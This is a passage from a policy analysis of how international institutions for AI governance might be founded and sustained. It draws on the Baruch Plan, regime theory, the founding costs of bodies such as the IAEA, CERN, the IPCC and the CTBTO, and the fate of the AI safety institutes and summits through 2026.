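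A neutral inspectorate could also help by reporting only whether a state was complying. Coe and Vaynman warn that both sides must believe that it is impartial and that the rival's spies have not infiltrated it. The second belief is hard to hold after US intelligence used UN weapons inspections to spy on Iraq in the 1990s.

### The Baruch Plan

In 1946 the United States, then the only country with atomic bombs, offered to put the technology under international control. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) studies this episode for lessons about later technologies, including AI.

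The offer began as a report for the State Department, which a committee under Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal completed in March 1946. Its technical advisers, led by the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer, started from the view that inspections alone would not be enough. They proposed a UN authority that would own all the raw materials for atomic energy and carry out every activity with a military use. Countries could still run power plants, using fuel that the authority had treated to make it hard to turn into a bomb, though this method turned out not to work. The authority would spread its own plants among several countries, so that no single state would hold them all if the arrangement collapsed.

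President Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the American proposal, largely because Congress would accept him. On 14 June, Baruch told the new UN Atomic Energy Commission that it had to choose "between the quick and the dead" (Williams, 2005). He had made the plan friendlier to business by having private companies do the mining and refining. He had also made it tougher on violators, who would face swift punishment, possibly by atomic attack, that no permanent member of the Security Council could veto.

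Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, answered with a plan of his own.

| | Baruch Plan | Gromyko Plan |
|---|---|---|
| First step | A survey of Soviet resources | A ban on atomic weapons |
| American bombs | Given up at a later stage | Destroyed within three months of the treaty taking effect |
| Oversight | An international authority with control of dangerous activities | Two UN committees under the Security Council |
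| Violations | International punishment, without a veto | Penalties under each country's own law; the veto stays |

Each plan required the other side to go first. Baruch's plan would have let the United States stop after the survey, knowing what the Soviet Union had and still holding all its own bombs. Zaidi and Dafoe call this a hidden American veto. Henry Wallace, the American commerce secretary, compared the negotiation to a card game in which the Soviet Union had only two cards, the secrecy of its research and of its uranium and thorium supplies. The plan required it to show both before the United States decided whether to keep playing. Gromyko's plan put the risk on the United States, which would have destroyed its bombs while relying on oversight that the Soviet Union could block.

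In December 1946 ten members of the commission voted for the American plan and none against, but the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which in practice defeated it. The United States and the Soviet Union had both continued their atomic programmes during the talks. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, and the world's stockpile of nuclear weapons grew from fewer than 20 in 1947 to more than 10,000 by 1959.

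Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that the plan had several reasons to fail, each sufficient on its own. Many American officials wanted the bomb as a counterweight to the larger Soviet army, and expected the United States to be the only country with it for many years. Stalin had committed himself to building his own bomb after August 1945 and did not want foreign inspectors in the Soviet Union. By the middle of 1946 both governments were negotiating mainly for propaganda. Baruch made things worse by fighting over the veto. His critics pointed out that if a country broke the treaty, the others could respond as they liked, including by going to war, whatever the Security Council's rules. By then he had told the American public so often how much the veto mattered that he could hardly back down.

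Mutual hostility did not by itself rule out a deal. States have achieved arms control in tense periods as well as calm ones, according to an analysis in War on the Rocks. But Zaidi and Dafoe doubt that more competent diplomacy would have saved this plan. Stalin would probably have regarded any inspections thorough enough to reassure the Americans as a threat to his state.

The case only partly supports Fearon's theory. American officials who thought time was on their side saw little harm in waiting, as he would expect. He finds the same attitude in 1955, when Secretary of State John Foster Dulles argued against giving up American bargaining power for little in return, because the Soviet economy could not keep up with the arms race. But Fearon's theory concerns standoffs in which some deal is acceptable to both states, and in 1946 there may not have been one. Gromyko said forty years later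 that Stalin would certainly not have given up his own bomb. The Baruch Plan is better evidence for the monitoring dilemma, and for how hard it is to sequence concessions when only one side already has the weapon.

AI differs from nuclear weapons in several ways, most of which make international control look harder for AI. Governments owned the early nuclear programmes, whereas private companies build most advanced AI and already sell it across the economy. Hiroshima had shown what a nuclear bomb could do, while the worst dangers of AI are still partly theoretical. A country that can strike back after a nuclear attack gains much less from additional bombs, but there is no obvious point at which a country would have enough AI. Zaidi and Dafoe also think nuclear activity is easier to verify, though Belfield's argument about the concentrated supply chain for chips suggests the opposite.

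In one respect, a bargain may be easier to reach today than in 1946, when only the United States had atomic bombs to give up. The United States and China both have advanced models and large data centres, so they could make concessions in parallel, although the American share of computing power is much larger. Zaidi and Dafoe think a balanced bargain would have been easier to find in 1946 if power had been closer to equal.

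### Not knowing who will win

The parties discussed so far knew which terms would suit them. *The politics of international regime formation* (Young, 1989) offers a more hopeful account, which Young calls institutional bargaining. Negotiators often cannot predict how a set of rules will affect their own country over the years. When they cannot, they have less reason to hold out and more reason to accept terms that would be tolerable whether the rules end up helping or hurting their country.

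Suppose that, in the earlier example, the terms now favour either the state that leads in AI or the one that is behind, with the favoured state getting 6 a year and the other 4. If both states are certain who will lead, they are in the same standoff as before. If both put the first state's chance of leading at 60%, it expects 5.2 a year from terms that favour the leader and 4.8 from the alternative, and the second state expects the reverse. The difference between the two sets of terms is then worth 0.4 a year to each state, down from 2. At a discount rate of 10%, this shortens the average standoff in Fearon's model from two and a half years to about five months. At even odds, each state expects 5 a year from either set of terms, so neither has a reason to hold out.

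A long-lived agreement therefore raises the value of favourable terms, as Fearon argues, but also makes it harder to tell which terms will turn out to be favourable. This second effect, which Young describes, should be stronger where fortunes change quickly, as they often do in AI.

Most governments, though, face little uncertainty of this kind. They do not expect to lead in AI under any likely future, and they already know they want chips, training and a vote. Some terms, such as the choice of headquarters or a permanent seat on the council, also have predictable winners whoever leads. Young's argument applies mainly to the few states that could plausibly come first, and only if they admit they might not. In 1946 the length of the American lead was very uncertain, but the officials who mattered were confident about it and held out. Two governments each sure of winning might agree that the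 rules should favour the leader, or see no need for rules.

According to a New Books Network summary, Jane Vaynman argues in *Enemies in Agreement* (2026) that uncertainty caused by a change of leader or by social unrest can make arms control between adversaries possible.

Doubt about who will win can make agreement easier, but doubt about where the danger begins makes it harder, and stopped people from contributing in Barrett and Dannenberg's experiments. Better information may reduce both doubts at once, because a scientific panel that measured the most capable models well enough to show where the danger begins would probably also show which country was ahead.

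## Founding costs compared with running costs

States that have agreed on voting rules, a headquarters and inspections do not have to agree on them again every year. Once founded, an institution may therefore survive in conditions in which states would not found it. The best-known version of this argument is in Robert Keohane's *After Hegemony* (1984), a study of economic cooperation among rich market economies.

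The International Monetary Fund and the GATT, the agreement that governed world trade at the time, had outlived the period of American dominance that produced them. Many political scientists then thought that such cooperation depended on one dominant state and would decline along with American power. Keohane explains their survival by arguing that regimes, the rules and procedures that states expect one another to follow in some area, with or without an organisation attached, are easier to maintain than to create. Creating one usually takes a dominant state, as with the Fund and the GATT, or a sudden crisis, as with the International Energy Agency, which oil-importing countries set up in 1974.

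An institution can cost far more to run than it did to found and still be easy to maintain in Keohane's sense, because its members only have to decide whether its future benefits are worth its future costs.

### Why existing institutions have an advantage

Running an existing institution costs less than founding a new one, partly because its members have already paid for trained staff and working procedures. The money and effort they spent are sunk costs, which cannot be recovered and strictly speaking should not affect anyone's decision to continue, but the staff and procedures are still useful. An AI inspectorate with a hundred experienced inspectors can offer next year's inspections for little more than their salaries, whereas a rival scheme would have to find and train its own inspectors.

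Existing institutions also lower transaction costs, the costs of reaching and managing a deal. Keohane starts from an argument by the economist Ronald Coase. Soot from a paint factory dirties a laundry's washing. The laundry could protect itself for $20,000, while the factory could stop the soot for $10,000. Even if the law allows the soot, the laundry can pay the factory $15,000 to stop, and both come out ahead. This works only if legal rights are clear, both sides are fully informed and bargaining is free. World politics meets none of these conditions, and Keohane thinks governments value institutions because they partly make up for this.

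An established body has a meeting place, a secretariat and a set of rules, so each further agreement takes less effort than it would from scratch. A standards body that had agreed on how to measure a model's capabilities could reuse that measure in a later rule on reporting accidents. Governments can also trade concessions more easily inside one body, because the same ministry often handles both what a country gives up and what it gets in return. The founders have none of these advantages when they negotiate the first agreement.

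Governments also have more trouble judging each other's intentions before an institution exists than after. A buyer who cannot tell a good used car from a bad one offers less for both, so owners of good cars may refuse to sell. Governments similarly give less weight to a promise when they cannot judge whether the other side intends to keep it. Keohane thinks this puts secretive governments at a disadvantage, since potential partners cannot tell how committed they are. Once an institution exists, its reports go to all members, and officials who meet regularly learn what their counterparts are likely to do.

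This reason is weaker for AI inspections than for trade, because the trade-off Coe and Vaynman describe rarely arises when a trading partner learns more about a state's tariff policy.

Reputation gives members a reason to keep to the rules even when a particular rule hurts them. Keohane does not expect much from direct punishment, because each member would rather leave it to someone else. By the early 1980s, members had used the GATT's retaliation provisions only once, without success. But a member with a reputation for breaking rules will get worse terms in its next negotiation. Reputation protects only existing institutions, because a state that declines to found one has broken no promise. It also works only if others notice the violation, and they might not if it took place inside a data centre.

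Finally, members who dislike an institution have to consider how hard it would be to replace. They may obey rules they consider inferior because no better set is politically feasible, and Keohane expects them to amend what they have rather than start again. He adds that if regimes took no effort to build, there would be little point in building them, since governments could simply make a deal whenever a problem arose.

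### What a founding cost consists of

Some of the founding cost is money. The *Report of the Preparatory Commission of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1957) gives an unusually clear account of it. The commission, which prepared the agency's opening, was to cost $399,000. Furniture, books and other equipment would cost another $400,000, and bringing new staff to Vienna would add about $200,000 to normal staff costs. These one-off costs total about $1 million, or roughly $12 million in today's money, for an agency with 369 planned posts. The commission expected the host government to pay for most of the building work.

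The other part is political and does not appear in any budget. It includes concessions, ratification, the freedom of action that members give up, and the time and goodwill that leaders then cannot use for another treaty. This part seems to have been much larger for most of the bodies described below.

### When members found, keep and leave

Let *b* be the yearly benefit of an institution to its members together, *m* its yearly running cost including the cost of complying, and *r* the rate at which members discount the future. The founding cost is *F*. The exit cost *X* is what members lose by leaving, for example through damage to their reputations. If *b* and *m* stay the same for ever, the members gain by founding the institution when

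(*b* − *m*) / *r* > *F*

and gain by keeping it when

(*b* − *m*) / *r* > −*X*

Dividing by *r* turns a yearly sum into its value today. Suppose *b* is 12, *m* is 10 and *r* is 5%. The institution brings in a net 2 a year, which is worth 40 today, because 40 invested at 5% would also yield 2 a year. If founding it costs 60, the members do not found it. If it already existed, they would keep it even if leaving cost nothing, since 40 is more than zero.

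With an exit cost of 60, members would stay until *b* fell below 7. At that point they lose 3 a year by staying, a loss with a present value of 60, which equals the exit cost. To found the same body, they would need a *b* above 13. If the benefit is between 7 and 13, members would keep an existing institution but would not found a new one. The width of this range depends on how patient the members are.

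| Yearly discount rate | Benefit above which members found it | Benefit below which they leave |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 11.8 | 8.2 |
| 5% | 13 | 7 |
| 10% | 16 | 4 |

Impatient governments need a larger benefit before they will found an institution, and they put up with more before leaving one, because the costs of founding and exit are both immediate. Patience causes delay in Fearon's bargaining model, but here it makes founding more likely. Members with a discount rate of 3% would found the body that members with a rate of 5% reject.

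Replacement is rare because it means paying the founding cost again. If that cost is 60 and the discount rate is 5%, members should build a new institution only if it would be better than the old one by more than 3 a year. Running costs of 10 a year have a present value of 200, more than three times the founding cost, even though the institution counts as easy to maintain.

The model's biggest omission is the collective-action problem, because it treats the members as a single decision-maker. Suppose ten equal members share the benefit of 12 and the cost of 10, so that each gains 0.2 a year. If one leaves and the others keep the body running at 90% of its strength, the one that left still receives a benefit of 1.08 a year and pays nothing. It is 0.88 a year better off than if it had stayed, or 17.6 in present value. Its share of the exit cost is only 6, so it leaves, and the others have the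 same incentive.

Keohane's argument is therefore strongest for institutions that can withhold their benefits from outsiders. He points out that most economic regimes can do this, as when the IMF lends only to its members. A body that lowered the risk of an AI catastrophe could not withhold that benefit, so its members would be tempted to free ride every year, as well as at the founding.

The model also leaves out the value of waiting. Suppose members will learn in a year whether the benefit is 17 or 10, with both equally likely. Founding now has an expected value of 70 and costs 60, a gain of 10. If they wait, they can found the body only if the benefit turns out to be 17, and the expected gain is about 38 in today's terms. Governments unsure how dangerous AI will become may therefore delay a decision without being short-sighted. But the calculation assumes they lose only one year's net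 benefit by waiting, which is wrong if the year could bring a disaster or a technical lead that makes agreement impossible.

The model also omits the possibility that states bear much of the founding cost and still don't get the institution, as happened with the nuclear test ban. It doesn't cover a member that formally remains but stops paying or complying, either. Keohane himself, in *The Demand for International Regimes* (1982), treats leaving as always open to states.

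### Four founding histories

The IAEA, CERN, the IPCC and the organisation that monitors the nuclear test ban do work that resembles the four tasks of an AI safety institution, and they differ greatly in what they cost to found and run.

| Body | Years from proposal to operation | Budgets |
|---|---|---|
| IAEA | About 4 (1953–1957) | First: $4.1 million, to the end of 1958. Latest: €442 million for 2026 |
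| CERN | About 5 (1949–1954) | Latest: CHF 1,232 million from member states for 2026 |
| IPCC | About 1 (1987–1988) | Latest: CHF 6.9 million spent in 2025 |
| Nuclear test ban organisation | About 3 for the preparatory body (1994–1997); treaty still not in force | First: $27.7 million for 1997. Latest: $139 million for 2026 |

President Eisenhower proposed the IAEA in December 1953, seven years after the Baruch Plan failed. His proposal was much more modest, since the agency would mainly promote peaceful uses of atomic energy and would own no country's nuclear industry. Bechhoefer and Stein (1957), in *Atoms for Peace*, report that all 82 states at the conference on the agency's statute supported the resulting text, and that 70 signed the statute on 26 October 1956.

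The founders could agree so widely partly because inspections would come later. The first budget included no money for inspections, on the assumption that they would add no expense in the first year. Fischer, who worked for the preparatory commission, recalls that for several years after 1957 the agency "had no safeguards and nothing to safeguard". According to Time's *Lost Momentum*, two years after it opened the agency had 403 staff and had closed one deal, a sale of Canadian uranium to Japan.

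Verification is now the agency's largest programme. The IAEA's *The Agency's Programme and Budget 2026–2027* (2025) allots it €171.4 million for 2026, or 39% of the operating budget. Adjusted for inflation, the regular budget is more than ten times what it was in the first year. Founding the IAEA therefore cost very little compared with what its members have since spent on running it, and they accepted the most intrusive part of the work only gradually.

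IAEA members had to agree separately on who would pay for inspections. The IAEA's *Scale of Assessment of Member States' Contributions towards the Regular Budget* (2025) describes an arrangement that spared many members part of this cost and charged others more. The agency began phasing out this relief in 2006, and for some members the process takes 25 years.

CERN has the highest running cost of the four. The physicist Louis de Broglie proposed a European laboratory in 1949, and twelve states signed its founding treaty, which took effect in 1954. CERN's members now pay more each year than the IAEA's regular budget. Germany, Britain and France provide 48% of the total from 25 members, according to CERN's table of contributions for 2026.

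Equipment that CERN buys long after its founding can cost more than founding a new organisation would. A planned collider in a 91-kilometre tunnel would cost about CHF 15 billion, according to a CERN brochure. That is about twelve years of members' contributions, and most of it would come from the regular budget. The members do not need a new treaty, a new site or a new way of sharing costs, an advantage of the kind Keohane describes. But they still have to find political support and money, and Nikhef's *CERN Council plans for decision on new accelerator in 2028* (2026) reports that they have not yet committed themselves.

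CERN also recovers some money from states that join after others have founded it. When Slovenia became a full member in 2025, it paid a special contribution of CHF 4.1 million, about 1.25 times its yearly share (Brouwer, 2026, *Annual Progress Report status for 2025*).

The IPCC was easy to found because two existing UN bodies, the World Meteorological Organization and the UN Environment Programme, set it up in 1988 without a treaty. It published its first report in 1990. It is cheap to run because scientists write the reports without pay. But members can also easily stop contributing, so in the model's terms *X* is small as well as *F* and *m*. The panel spent CHF 6.9 million in 2025 and received only CHF 3.8 million, which reduced its reserves from CHF 17.8 million to CHF 14.7 million (IPCC 2026). Inside Climate News' *Global Climate Panel Faces Strife, Potential Funding Crunch* attributes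 the decline partly to the loss of American money, though the panel's chair, Jim Skea, expects it to have enough for the reports planned up to 2029.

The test ban organisation has paid most of its founding costs but has not overcome the political obstacles. States adopted the treaty in 1996, but it takes effect only when all 44 listed countries with nuclear reactors have ratified it. Meanwhile, a preparatory commission has been building the system to verify it. The Acronym Institute reports that the commission's first session, in November 1996, ended without any substantive decision on an initial programme of up to $4 million. The following year the commission had a budget of $27.7 million and a staff of 80, according to CTBTO (1997).

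By the middle of 2025, 301 of the 321 planned monitoring stations were in place. CTBTO's *Background Document by the Provisional Technical Secretariat* (2025) puts the commission's total budget since 1997 at $3.15 billion. Installing and upgrading stations took $558 million of that, or 18%, even though the commission had to build a worldwide network of instruments. The network cost about as much as four years of operation at the commission's 2026 budget of $139 million.

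But the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty cannot take effect until all 44 listed countries ratify it. Only 35 have, and the other nine can block it indefinitely. Until it takes effect, no state can demand an on-site inspection, so the 178 that have ratified have a working detection system without the strongest check it was meant to support. Spending on the scale of these budgets could not have secured the missing ratifications.

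The case also supports Keohane in part. For almost thirty years, signatories have kept paying for a treaty that does not yet bind anyone, which would be hard to explain if they reconsidered the whole project from scratch each year. They have been less willing to pay more. The commission adopted a budget for 2026 and 2027 with no increase for inflation (CTBTO, 2026). IAEA members did the same, cutting €51 million from the agency's proposal for the two years.

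### What an AI institution would cost

*A Financial Primer on a New International AI Organization* (Curl, 2024) provides the most detailed published estimate for AI. It reviews the budgets of 20 existing international bodies, grouped by what they do. Its figures cover only yearly spending. The founding costs in the table below are rough extrapolations from the four histories above and include only financial costs.

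| Task | Cost to found | Yearly budget, from Curl | Main political obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific assessment | A few million dollars | $5–50 million | Choosing experts whom all governments trust |
| Setting standards | $10–50 million | $50–500 million | Agreeing on rules that favour nobody's companies |
| Verification | $10–50 million with inspectors only; perhaps $500 million or more with its own monitoring equipment | $50–500 million | Admitting foreign inspectors |
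| Joint safety research | Tens of millions of dollars with rented computers; billions with its own large data centre | $1–10 billion, less if limited to safety | Access to the labs' models |

An existing body can do most of the work of founding a scientific assessment panel, as happened with the IPCC, and the UN has already created a panel for AI. Curl expects an AI panel to cost more to run than the IPCC. AI changes too fast for a report every five to seven years, and experts are unlikely to keep updating a report without pay.

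The estimated cost of founding a standards body assumes an office somewhat like the IAEA's in 1957. Governments that disagree about such a body can run national institutes instead. In 2024 the British AI safety institute had a budget of £100 million and did work ranging from standards to research grants, while the American one had $10 million and mainly evaluated models. Each government could set its own priorities and spending, whereas in a joint body it would have to negotiate both.

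The cost of verification depends heavily on the method. Inspectors who visit data centres and read records need offices and training. Tamper-proof equipment would first have to be developed and then installed in every large data centre, and the $558 million spent on the test ban stations is only a loose guide to what that might cost. Charging the labs would not raise much at the rates Curl considers. If about 45 companies each paid $200,000 for an audit, the fees would bring in $9 million a year. That is between 2% and 18% of the cost of a body that enforces standards, depending on where in his range the cost falls.

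Joint research has the widest range of costs. Curl doubts that an international laboratory could match the computing power of private companies that plan to spend hundreds of billions of dollars on data centres. A laboratory that studied only risks could manage with much less, because it would mostly test and adjust existing models. Curl cites the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit that spent about $30 million a year on computing, as an example of what a small budget can do.

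A cheaper laboratory could still struggle to attract the states it needs. Keohane notes that states with much to gain and little to offer are often the most eager to join schemes for sharing research, and that such schemes fail without the stronger states. He cites a study that found severe problems of this kind in the International Energy Agency's research programme.

Curl's estimates are two years old, each range spans a factor of ten, and none of the 20 bodies regulates a technology that changes as fast as AI. Even so, the budgets for assessment, standards and verification are small for the governments concerned. For a body that enforces standards, Curl thinks a lack of political will is a bigger barrier than funding, because the few countries that control the chip supply have little reason to hand that control to others.

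### When members must forgo capability

These budgets leave out what members lose by complying. For scientific assessment, that loss is close to nothing. For joint research, it is mainly the money and researchers they contribute, unless they must also share discoveries that give them an advantage. Members can lose far more under standards and verification, because the rules may stop a lab from training or releasing a model that it would otherwise have sold or that its government would have used.

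Belfield expects regulation to cost labs only a small fraction of what they spend on development. This is plausible for risk assessments, usage reports and safety tests. But he also proposes that governments halt training runs that break the rules, and a halt could cost much more. A data centre that costs $100 billion and is useful for five years loses about $20 billion in value each year. Rules that left it idle for three months would cost the owner $5 billion, ten times the highest yearly budget in Curl's range for an inspectorate. Delaying a single model would cost less, because the owner could use the computers for something else.

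A government's losses are harder to measure in dollars. A state that observes the limits may fall behind in military or economic power if a rival does not observe them, and unlike the founding cost, this loss can grow every year.

The institution in the earlier example has a benefit of 12 a year and a running cost of 10. That cost might consist of 2 for staff and paperwork and 8 for the value of the capability that members give up. If that value rises by 10% a year and the benefit stays at 12, the running cost exceeds the benefit in the third year. After a little more than five years, the yearly loss exceeds 3, and members leave even though leaving costs them 60. Members who foresee this leave earlier or never join.

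The benefit could grow too, however. More capable models are more tempting to build, but they may also be more dangerous, in which case limiting them prevents more harm. If the benefit also grew by 10% a year, the institution would become more valuable over time. Whether members stayed would then depend on whether they thought the danger was growing faster than the gains from building the models.

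A limit on advanced AI might be easier to establish than to maintain, contrary to Keohane's rule. States could sign while the limit was well above anything they could build, and they would sacrifice something only when their labs reached it. The United States and China would bear nearly all of that sacrifice.

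## Whether institutions are as easy to keep as the theory says

Most of the evidence that institutions are easier to keep than to create comes from institutions that lasted. The IMF and the GATT had survived long enough for Keohane to study them, and the IAEA, CERN, the IPCC and the test ban organisation all still exist. People tend to forget the bodies that failed and so overestimate how long institutions last, an error known as survivorship bias.

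Suppose states create two organisations every year, one that lasts 10 years and one that lasts 90. Half of all the organisations created last 90 years, but an observer after a century would find 10 of the short-lived kind and 90 of the long-lived kind surviving, and might conclude that nine out of ten last that long.

Counting survivors is also not enough, because an organisation can outlive its purpose. It may still do the job its founders gave it, work on a changed mandate, or continue without much effect, or its members may dissolve it. In *Operationalizing Institutional Vitality*, Gray (2026) uses four similar categories and warns that a stagnating organisation can look much the same from outside as one preparing to change.

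### How often organisations die

*When do member state withdrawals lead to the death of international organizations?* (von Borzyskowski and Vabulas, 2024) credits Mette Eilstrup-Sangiovanni with showing that more than a third of international organisations have died, although political scientists long assumed that they rarely do. Between 1815 and 2005, states founded 561 organisations with at least three members, a secretariat and regular meetings. By 2015, 218 of these (39%) no longer existed. Their average age at death was 23 years.

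The figure depends on what counts as a death. Almost half of the 218 had merged or been replaced, as the League of Nations was by the United Nations. In their own analysis, von Borzyskowski and Vabulas count such organisations as still alive, and find that 136 of 532, about a quarter, have died. Only 0.7% die in an average year, which helps explain why the older view seemed plausible, but that risk adds up to about 30% over fifty years. Major organisations die less often than minor ones, though *The Death of Major International Organizations* still identifies 21 that have died since 1815.

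Organisations are much more likely to end in some decades than in others. The share of existing organisations that ended was 25% in the 1930s, 29% in the 1940s, about 5% in the 1980s and 18% in the 1990s. An institution meant to hold rival powers to an agreement would have to survive the periods in which organisations are most likely to end.

An institution's survival also depends on the kind of work it does. The estimates by von Borzyskowski and Vabulas imply that technical and scientific organisations die at about half the rate of economic ones, and security organisations at about 1.75 times the economic rate, although the security estimate is less certain. An AI body that assesses the science would count as technical, whereas an inspectorate would be closer to a security organisation. Verification may therefore be the hardest task to sustain as well as to start.

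### Organisations that exist without effect

An international organisation can keep operating without achieving its purpose. Gray (2018), in *Life, Death, or Zombie?*, studied 70 organisations from 1948 to 2013, all meant to promote free trade among their members. Gray counted an organisation as dead in any year when the standard yearbook of international organisations omitted it or described it as inactive. For those still operating, Gray compared trade among members with the amount an economic model predicted from factors such as the size of their economies, the distance between them and shared languages. An organisation was "alive" if its members traded at least as much as predicted, and a "zombie" if they traded less.

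About 52% of the organisations were alive, 38% were zombies and 10% were dead, so roughly four in five of those not doing their job still existed. The Arab Maghreb Union, founded in 1988, stopped holding meetings in 1994, when Libya refused to take its turn as president. Its members did not meet in full again until 2012.

Gray's trade test is crude because countries may trade less than the model predicts for reasons that no secretariat can change, and because an organisation that fails at trade may succeed at something else. ECOWAS, the West African bloc, made little progress on trade, but in 1990 it turned to security and went on to build what many people regard as the most effective peacekeeping system in Africa.

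Gray finds that organisations are more likely to stay alive if they can attract good staff and if those staff are free to make policy. The Caribbean trade bloc CARICOM put its secretariat in Georgetown, Guyana, partly to recognise the role of Guyana's prime minister in founding it. Guyana was then fairly well off for the region. By the early 2010s it was one of the poorest countries in the hemisphere, Georgetown had a high rate of violent crime, and the secretariat had trouble filling senior posts. Choosing a headquarters to reward a founding member can therefore weaken an organisation decades later. An AI body would also have to compete for experts with the labs, which can pay them far more.

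### What it costs to leave

In Keohane's theory, members stay partly because leaving would damage their reputations. The historical record gives this some support. *Why do Countries Walk Away from International Organizations?* (von Borzyskowski and Vabulas, 2026) counts 387 withdrawals between 1914 and 2022, or three to four a year across all countries and organisations. Governments carry out only about one in ten of their threats to leave. The two researchers put the share of leavers that later return at 40% in 2024 and at about half in 2026.

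Organisations usually survive withdrawals. In the 2024 analysis, the exit of an ordinary member had no clear effect on survival, and neither did the number of members that left. The exit of a founding member made an organisation about five times as likely to end in the following year, but this raised the risk only from 0.7% to less than 4%. A founder's exit may also result from an organisation's decline rather than cause it. The United States and Brazil dropped out of the International Tin Council in 1982, when falling demand was already making it hard for the council to support the price of tin. The council closed in 1990.

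More surprisingly, organisations that lost an economically powerful member tended to survive, and only five of 51 died. von Borzyskowski and Vabulas suggest that the loss can prompt reforms or leave a smaller group that agrees more easily. The size of the estimate deserves little weight, because it is so large that it suggests no organisation in the sample happened to die in the year after such an exit. But the pattern fits the American record. The United States left twelve organisations between 1919 and 2011. None of them died, and it later rejoined six.

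On 7 January 2026, President Trump ordered the United States to withdraw from 66 international bodies. The Federal Register's *Withdrawing the United States From International Organizations, Conventions, and Treaties* (2026) lists 35 bodies outside the UN and 31 within it. They include the IPCC and the UN's framework convention on climate change. For the UN bodies, withdrawal means ending American participation or funding as far as the law permits. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Withdraws the United States from International Organizations* (2026) says the United States is withdrawing because the bodies "no longer serve American interests".

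The number 66 makes the break look larger than it was. According to von Borzyskowski and Vabulas, the United States belongs to about 90 formal intergovernmental organisations, and only a handful of these are on the list. Most of the other non-UN entries are forums, coalitions, funds and programmes. Some UN entries have no member states to withdraw. One of these is the UN University, which published this analysis and so is not a neutral party. The United States kept its Security Council veto and its position as the World Bank's largest shareholder. The two researchers conclude that it is leaving smaller bodies where it has less influence.

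In September 2026 the United States also left the Council of Europe's anti-corruption group, which only Russia and Belarus had left before, according to *US withdraws from European anti-corruption panel* (Lee, 2026). In November it stayed away from the annual UN climate summit for the second year in a row. It may come back, as countries that leave often do. *The U.S. Quit Global Climate Talks* (Gelles and Friedman, 2026) reports that some people at the summit were already looking ahead to a return after the 2028 presidential election. The American exit from the climate convention itself is not due until 2027, according to *U.S. Democrats Press for Paris Agreement Return at COP31* (EconoTimes, 2026).

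These events suggest that exit costs can be much lower than the theory assumes. In the earlier example, with a running cost of 10 a year and a discount rate of 5%, an exit cost of 60 kept members in until the yearly benefit fell below 7. With no exit cost, they would leave once it fell below 10. Leaving can even bring a gain, since it appeals to some politicians' voters. If that appeal were worth 20 to a government, it would leave once the yearly benefit fell below 11, and so would abandon an institution that brought it 10.5 a year at a running cost of 10.

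A government may also worry less about its reputation when it leaves the last institution on a list than when it leaves the first. If it has just left sixty bodies, it has little reputation for staying to lose by leaving another.

Still, the choice of bodies suggests that leaving is easy mainly where the institution is weak. The American list includes none of the AI bodies founded since 2023, but that does not show commitment to them. A government has no need to withdraw from a body without binding rules, because it can send junior officials or nobody.

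Whether strong institutions drive members away is less clear. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas find that states are no more likely to leave organisations with tough enforcement, but their 2024 article cites work by Daßler and Heinkelmann-Wild that finds more withdrawals from organisations with greater authority. Both results are hard to apply to an AI inspectorate because states choose which organisations to join. The members of strict organisations are probably the states that mind strictness least, whereas the United States or China might join an inspectorate far more reluctantly.

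### The AI bodies since 2023

The AI bodies are too young for their survival to prove much. Only about 8% of the 561 organisations founded between 1815 and 2005 ceased to exist within ten years, so almost any organisation would survive its first three. How the AI bodies have changed is more informative.

After the first AI summit, held at Bletchley Park in England in 2023, several countries set up AI safety institutes. Chesterman (2026) points out in *Architecture Without an Architect?* that Britain and the United States had both renamed theirs within two years. The British one is now the AI Security Institute, and the American one is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

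An institution can change its name and keep doing the same work. In May 2026, well after dropping the word "safety" from its name, the American centre announced three of its agreements with labs to evaluate models before release. But the June 2026 executive order on early access to models gave the leading role to the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the cybersecurity agency CISA, and only a consultative role to the centre's parent agency. Tanner and colleagues note that the order does not mention testing, and that nobody yet knows whether the centre will be able to use the access it creates.

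The summits changed more. The 2025 meeting in Paris was an "AI Action" summit, and Chesterman writes that many attendees thought it was more like a trade show than a forum on managing AI. According to CSIS, the United States declined to sign even the summit's non-binding declaration. A host can choose a new theme without renegotiating anything, and India then called its own meeting the AI Impact Summit.

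The network that joins the institutes is harder to judge. Staff from the British, Japanese and South Korean institutes contributed to the 2026 Singapore Consensus, a list of priorities for safety research (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026), so the institutes are still active and working together. But their collaboration on the list is weak evidence that the network achieves anything, because Singapore organised the meeting that the list came from.

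The International AI Safety Report has kept its original task and has influenced laws and rules on AI. Participants in the expert discussion that Tanner and colleagues summarise noted that its risk categories appear in Chinese AI law. California's rules on reporting AI incidents also draw on it. No treaty supports the report and governments are free to ignore it, but parts of it are now in laws that would remain in force if it were no longer published.

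The UN's scientific panel is also doing what its founders intended. It plans a second annual report in time for the next Global Dialogue, and shorter briefs before then on subjects such as child safety.

In 2025 CSIS described the Global Dialogue as an annual meeting, but only one more session is certain. Despite its earlier opposition, the United States sent a White House adviser to speak at the first session in July 2026. Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026) notes that the General Assembly created the Dialogue by resolution, so a new Secretary-General could not abolish it but could give it less priority.

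| Body | Outcome by December 2026 | What could end or redirect it |
|---|---|---|
| British institute | Working, under a new name | A decision by one government |
| American institute | Working on a changed mandate | A decision by one government |
| Network of institutes | Exists; effect unclear | Members losing interest |
| AI summits | Continuing on a changed mandate | The next host's choice of theme |
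| International AI Safety Report | Working | Loss of funding or government support |
| UN scientific panel | Working | No renewal after three years |
| UN Global Dialogue | Too early to tell | No renewal after May 2027 |

No body in the table has dissolved. An existing institution usually continues unless its members act to end it, as the IAEA does, but the two UN bodies, the panel and the Dialogue, end unless the General Assembly renews them. Their opponents can therefore end them just by delaying renewal. Renewal should be easier than founding was, because the experts, officials and agreed texts are already in place, but it gives every government another chance to bargain over the terms.

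### Keeping the organisation and losing the purpose

All these AI bodies were easy to found, and they are easy to change for much the same reasons. Amending a treaty usually requires another round of negotiation and ratification, whereas a government can rename its own institute whenever it likes. The concessions and ratifications that make a treaty body hard to create also make it hard to redirect, so founders who avoid them to save time give up some protection against later changes.

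One could reply that the bodies survived *because* they could change. In 2025 the White House's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, called existential risk an "ideological fixation". An American institute with "safety" in its name might have closed under that administration, and its expertise would have been lost.

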